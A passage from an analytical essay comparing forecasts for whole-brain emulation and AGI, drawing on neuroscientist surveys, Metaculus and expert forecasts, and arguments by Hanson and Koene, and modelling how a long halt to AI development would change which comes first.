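| Grow neurons, run experiments on them and work out their rules | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

Most of these steps have to happen in sequence. Staff can't validate a mouse emulation without at least some results from the neuron experiments, and it would be reckless to scan a person before the mouse model works. The memo's estimate is about six months in total if everything succeeds the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, or, more realistically, over a year. Even that may be too short, because checking that an emulation learns normally means observing it over a long period, and a careful team might want to emulate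 a monkey first.

An emulation built by AI could arrive early, but it could not arrive before AI. Suppose AI always produces emulation five years after AI arrives, unless people have already achieved it without AI's help. With the independent dates used above, the average date for emulation moves from 2058 to about 2038, but the chance that it precedes AI stays at exactly 10%. Someone who forecasts an early date for emulation may therefore expect AI to arrive soon and do much of the work, rather than expect emulation to come first.

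### Dated forecasts and what they count

The best survey evidence on emulation is in *What are memories made of?* by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), who surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in how brains store memories, between August and October 2024. They asked by which years respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original brain and reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour.

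| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, although the invitation didn't mention emulation. Respondents also had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, which makes the median for humans imprecise.

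Schons gives a much earlier date, the late 2040s, partly because he means a generic human emulation, which doesn't have to preserve anybody's memories. Transformative capability doesn't require preserved memories either, so the survey's 2125 is probably too late for judging which technology arrives first. But the neuroscientists also gave a later date than Schons for the worm, putting the emulation of its 302 neurons at 2045.

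Forecasts for AI are mostly earlier, but they also describe different milestones. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and general AI in July 2033. By late July, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI had moved later, to August 2028, and the date for general AI had moved earlier, to October 2032, so the changes don't show that forecasters had become more or less optimistic overall.

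Other forecasts cover the automation of AI companies' own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability slightly below 30% that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. AI Futures, a forecasting group, tracks how much AI speeds up programming. In 2026 it set the threshold for an automated coder at a twentyfold speed-up, and estimated that the amount by which the speed-up exceeded normal human pace was doubling every five months. If the current speed-up is between twofold and fourfold, that trend would reach twentyfold in one to two years. An automated coder would still be less capable than an AI that could do most human jobs.

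*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

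| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s if things go well, possibly decades later |
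| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation indistinguishable from the original | 2125 |

The experts' median date for AI, 2050, is close enough to the estimates for emulation that either could come first. Schons's date is slightly earlier, although it is an optimistic estimate rather than a median. With emulation at 2058 and AI at 2050, emulation has a 33% chance of coming first if the dates are independent. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century would raise this to about 46%, if emulation kept to its own schedule. But a war or economic collapse that stopped AI for more than 70 years would probably stop emulation too.

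The overlap comes partly from the definitions. An emulation of an ordinary person wouldn't be better than top professionals at everything, so the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AI is harder to meet than the one used here for emulation. An AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person would arrive sooner than one meeting that standard. *Futures of Intelligence* also reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025.

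The overlap almost disappears if the neuroscientists are right about emulation. Their median date is 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075, which implies a standard deviation of about 39 years on the early side. Emulation would then have about a 3% chance of arriving before AI if AI's mean arrival date is 2050, and about a 1% chance if it is 2035. Uncertainty about AI therefore improves emulation's chance of arriving first only if emulation is possible within the next few decades.

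### Hanson's case for emulation first

Robin Hanson reached the opposite conclusion because he expected AI to progress very slowly. He had worked in AI research, and told Gizmodo that he had asked many experienced researchers how far their subfields had advanced in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, going the whole way would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson has argued that emulations would come first even if they took centuries.

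In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson named scanning, modelling and cheap computing as the technologies that emulation still lacked, and expected all three to be good enough within roughly a century. He accepts that emulation has to meet several requirements at once, but thinks a century is short compared with the time AI will take.

He still held this view in 2024, according to AISafety.info, though his timescale for AI may have shortened. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's show notes for *From Poetry to Programming* list "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" among the topics of an interview with him. Counting from the mid-2020s, human-level AI would arrive between about 2085 and 2115, well after the example's date for emulation.

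Hanson's ranking would follow if those dates for AI were right, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers he asked were judging progress before modern language models, and extrapolating at a constant rate is unreliable for a field that has since sped up. His subfield survey could still be right about abilities that have improved slowly, such as physical work in unfamiliar places. But his emulations must be cheap enough to replace people in almost all jobs, and current cost estimates are far above that level. For Hanson to be right, scanning and modelling must succeed and running costs must fall a long way while AI makes little further progress.

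### Koene's case for a hedge

*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that progress would slow sharply if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people should measure the distance to AGI in multiples of computing power instead of years. By his account, developers were increasing effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) by about 100,000 times in four years. He argued that this couldn't last, because single computing clusters would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and few organisations could pay much more.

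Koene argues that in that slower case, once clusters cost so much, building AGI by adding computing power would probably stop being worthwhile compared with hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, some of which might have to come from studying the brain. He recommends emulation research in particular because a brain's abilities may depend on several algorithms working together, and because researchers can check detailed models of real circuits more rigorously than general theories of brain function.

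The earlier calculation understates the effect of a possible stall in AI. Its bell curve for AI is only 10 years wide, so it gives almost no chance that AI takes until 2070. Suppose instead that AI has a 20% chance of stalling, and that a stall delays its arrival to 2070 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If AI stalls, emulation then has a 71% chance of arriving first. Including the 80% chance of no stall, emulation has a 22% chance overall, and almost two-thirds of that comes from the stall.

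A stall would not meet any of emulation's requirements, however. Researchers would still need a human scan and accurate models of neurons and synapses. They could use the clusters that AI companies had built, but the AI software that traces neurons and fits models might improve more slowly. On Koene's argument, brain-like AI also has a good chance of coming first. If AI needs a few ideas from the brain, developers can use them as soon as emulation researchers find them, without waiting for a whole-brain emulation. His hedge could therefore lead to AGI even if it never produced an emulation.

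There is no clear sign of such a stall in 2026. For example, Redwood Research nearly doubled its probability of early automation. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes several debates between optimists and sceptics that the year's evidence hasn't settled, and the spending limits in Aschenbrenner's argument are still a few years away.

### A long halt to AI

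Governments could also change the order by stopping advanced AI development for many years. The table assumes that a halt begins before AI arrives, lasts as planned, and delays AI by its full length. The arrival dates are otherwise the same as before and independent of each other.

| Length of halt | Chance emulation is first, if the halt doesn't slow it | Chance emulation is first, if the halt delays it by half as long |
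|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 24% | 16% |
| 20 years | 43% | 24% |
| 30 years | 65% | 33% |

The halt would have to last 23 years to give emulation an even chance of arriving first if it didn't affect emulation, and 46 years if it delayed emulation by half the halt's length.

How much a halt to AI development would slow emulation depends on the rules. A ban on training more powerful general-purpose models might not affect microscopes, laboratory work or specialised tracing software such as PATHFINDER. Emulation teams would lose the help of future AI systems that could do research, but they could still finish scanning and modelling more slowly. A ban on making advanced chips or running large clusters would hinder emulation more. Even one emulation needs a large cluster, so governments would have to exempt emulation projects and check that nobody used the machines to train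 AI.

The halt would also have to cover brain-like AI. Otherwise, developers could use discoveries from emulation research to build the kind of system the halt was meant to delay. Such a halt would be difficult to enforce, because the same model of a cortical circuit could be a step towards an emulation or part of a new AI.

Governments might instead call a halt after AGI had arrived but before anyone had made it much more powerful. AI would then have come first by the definition used here, but existing systems could help researchers finish an emulation within a year or so. Even a halt that short might collapse too early. If its risk of collapse is the same every month and it lasts 12 months on average, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the full 12 months. The 2026 memo's guess is that, even if emulations turned out to be useful for safety, there would be only a 10% chance that international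 politics permitted a halt.
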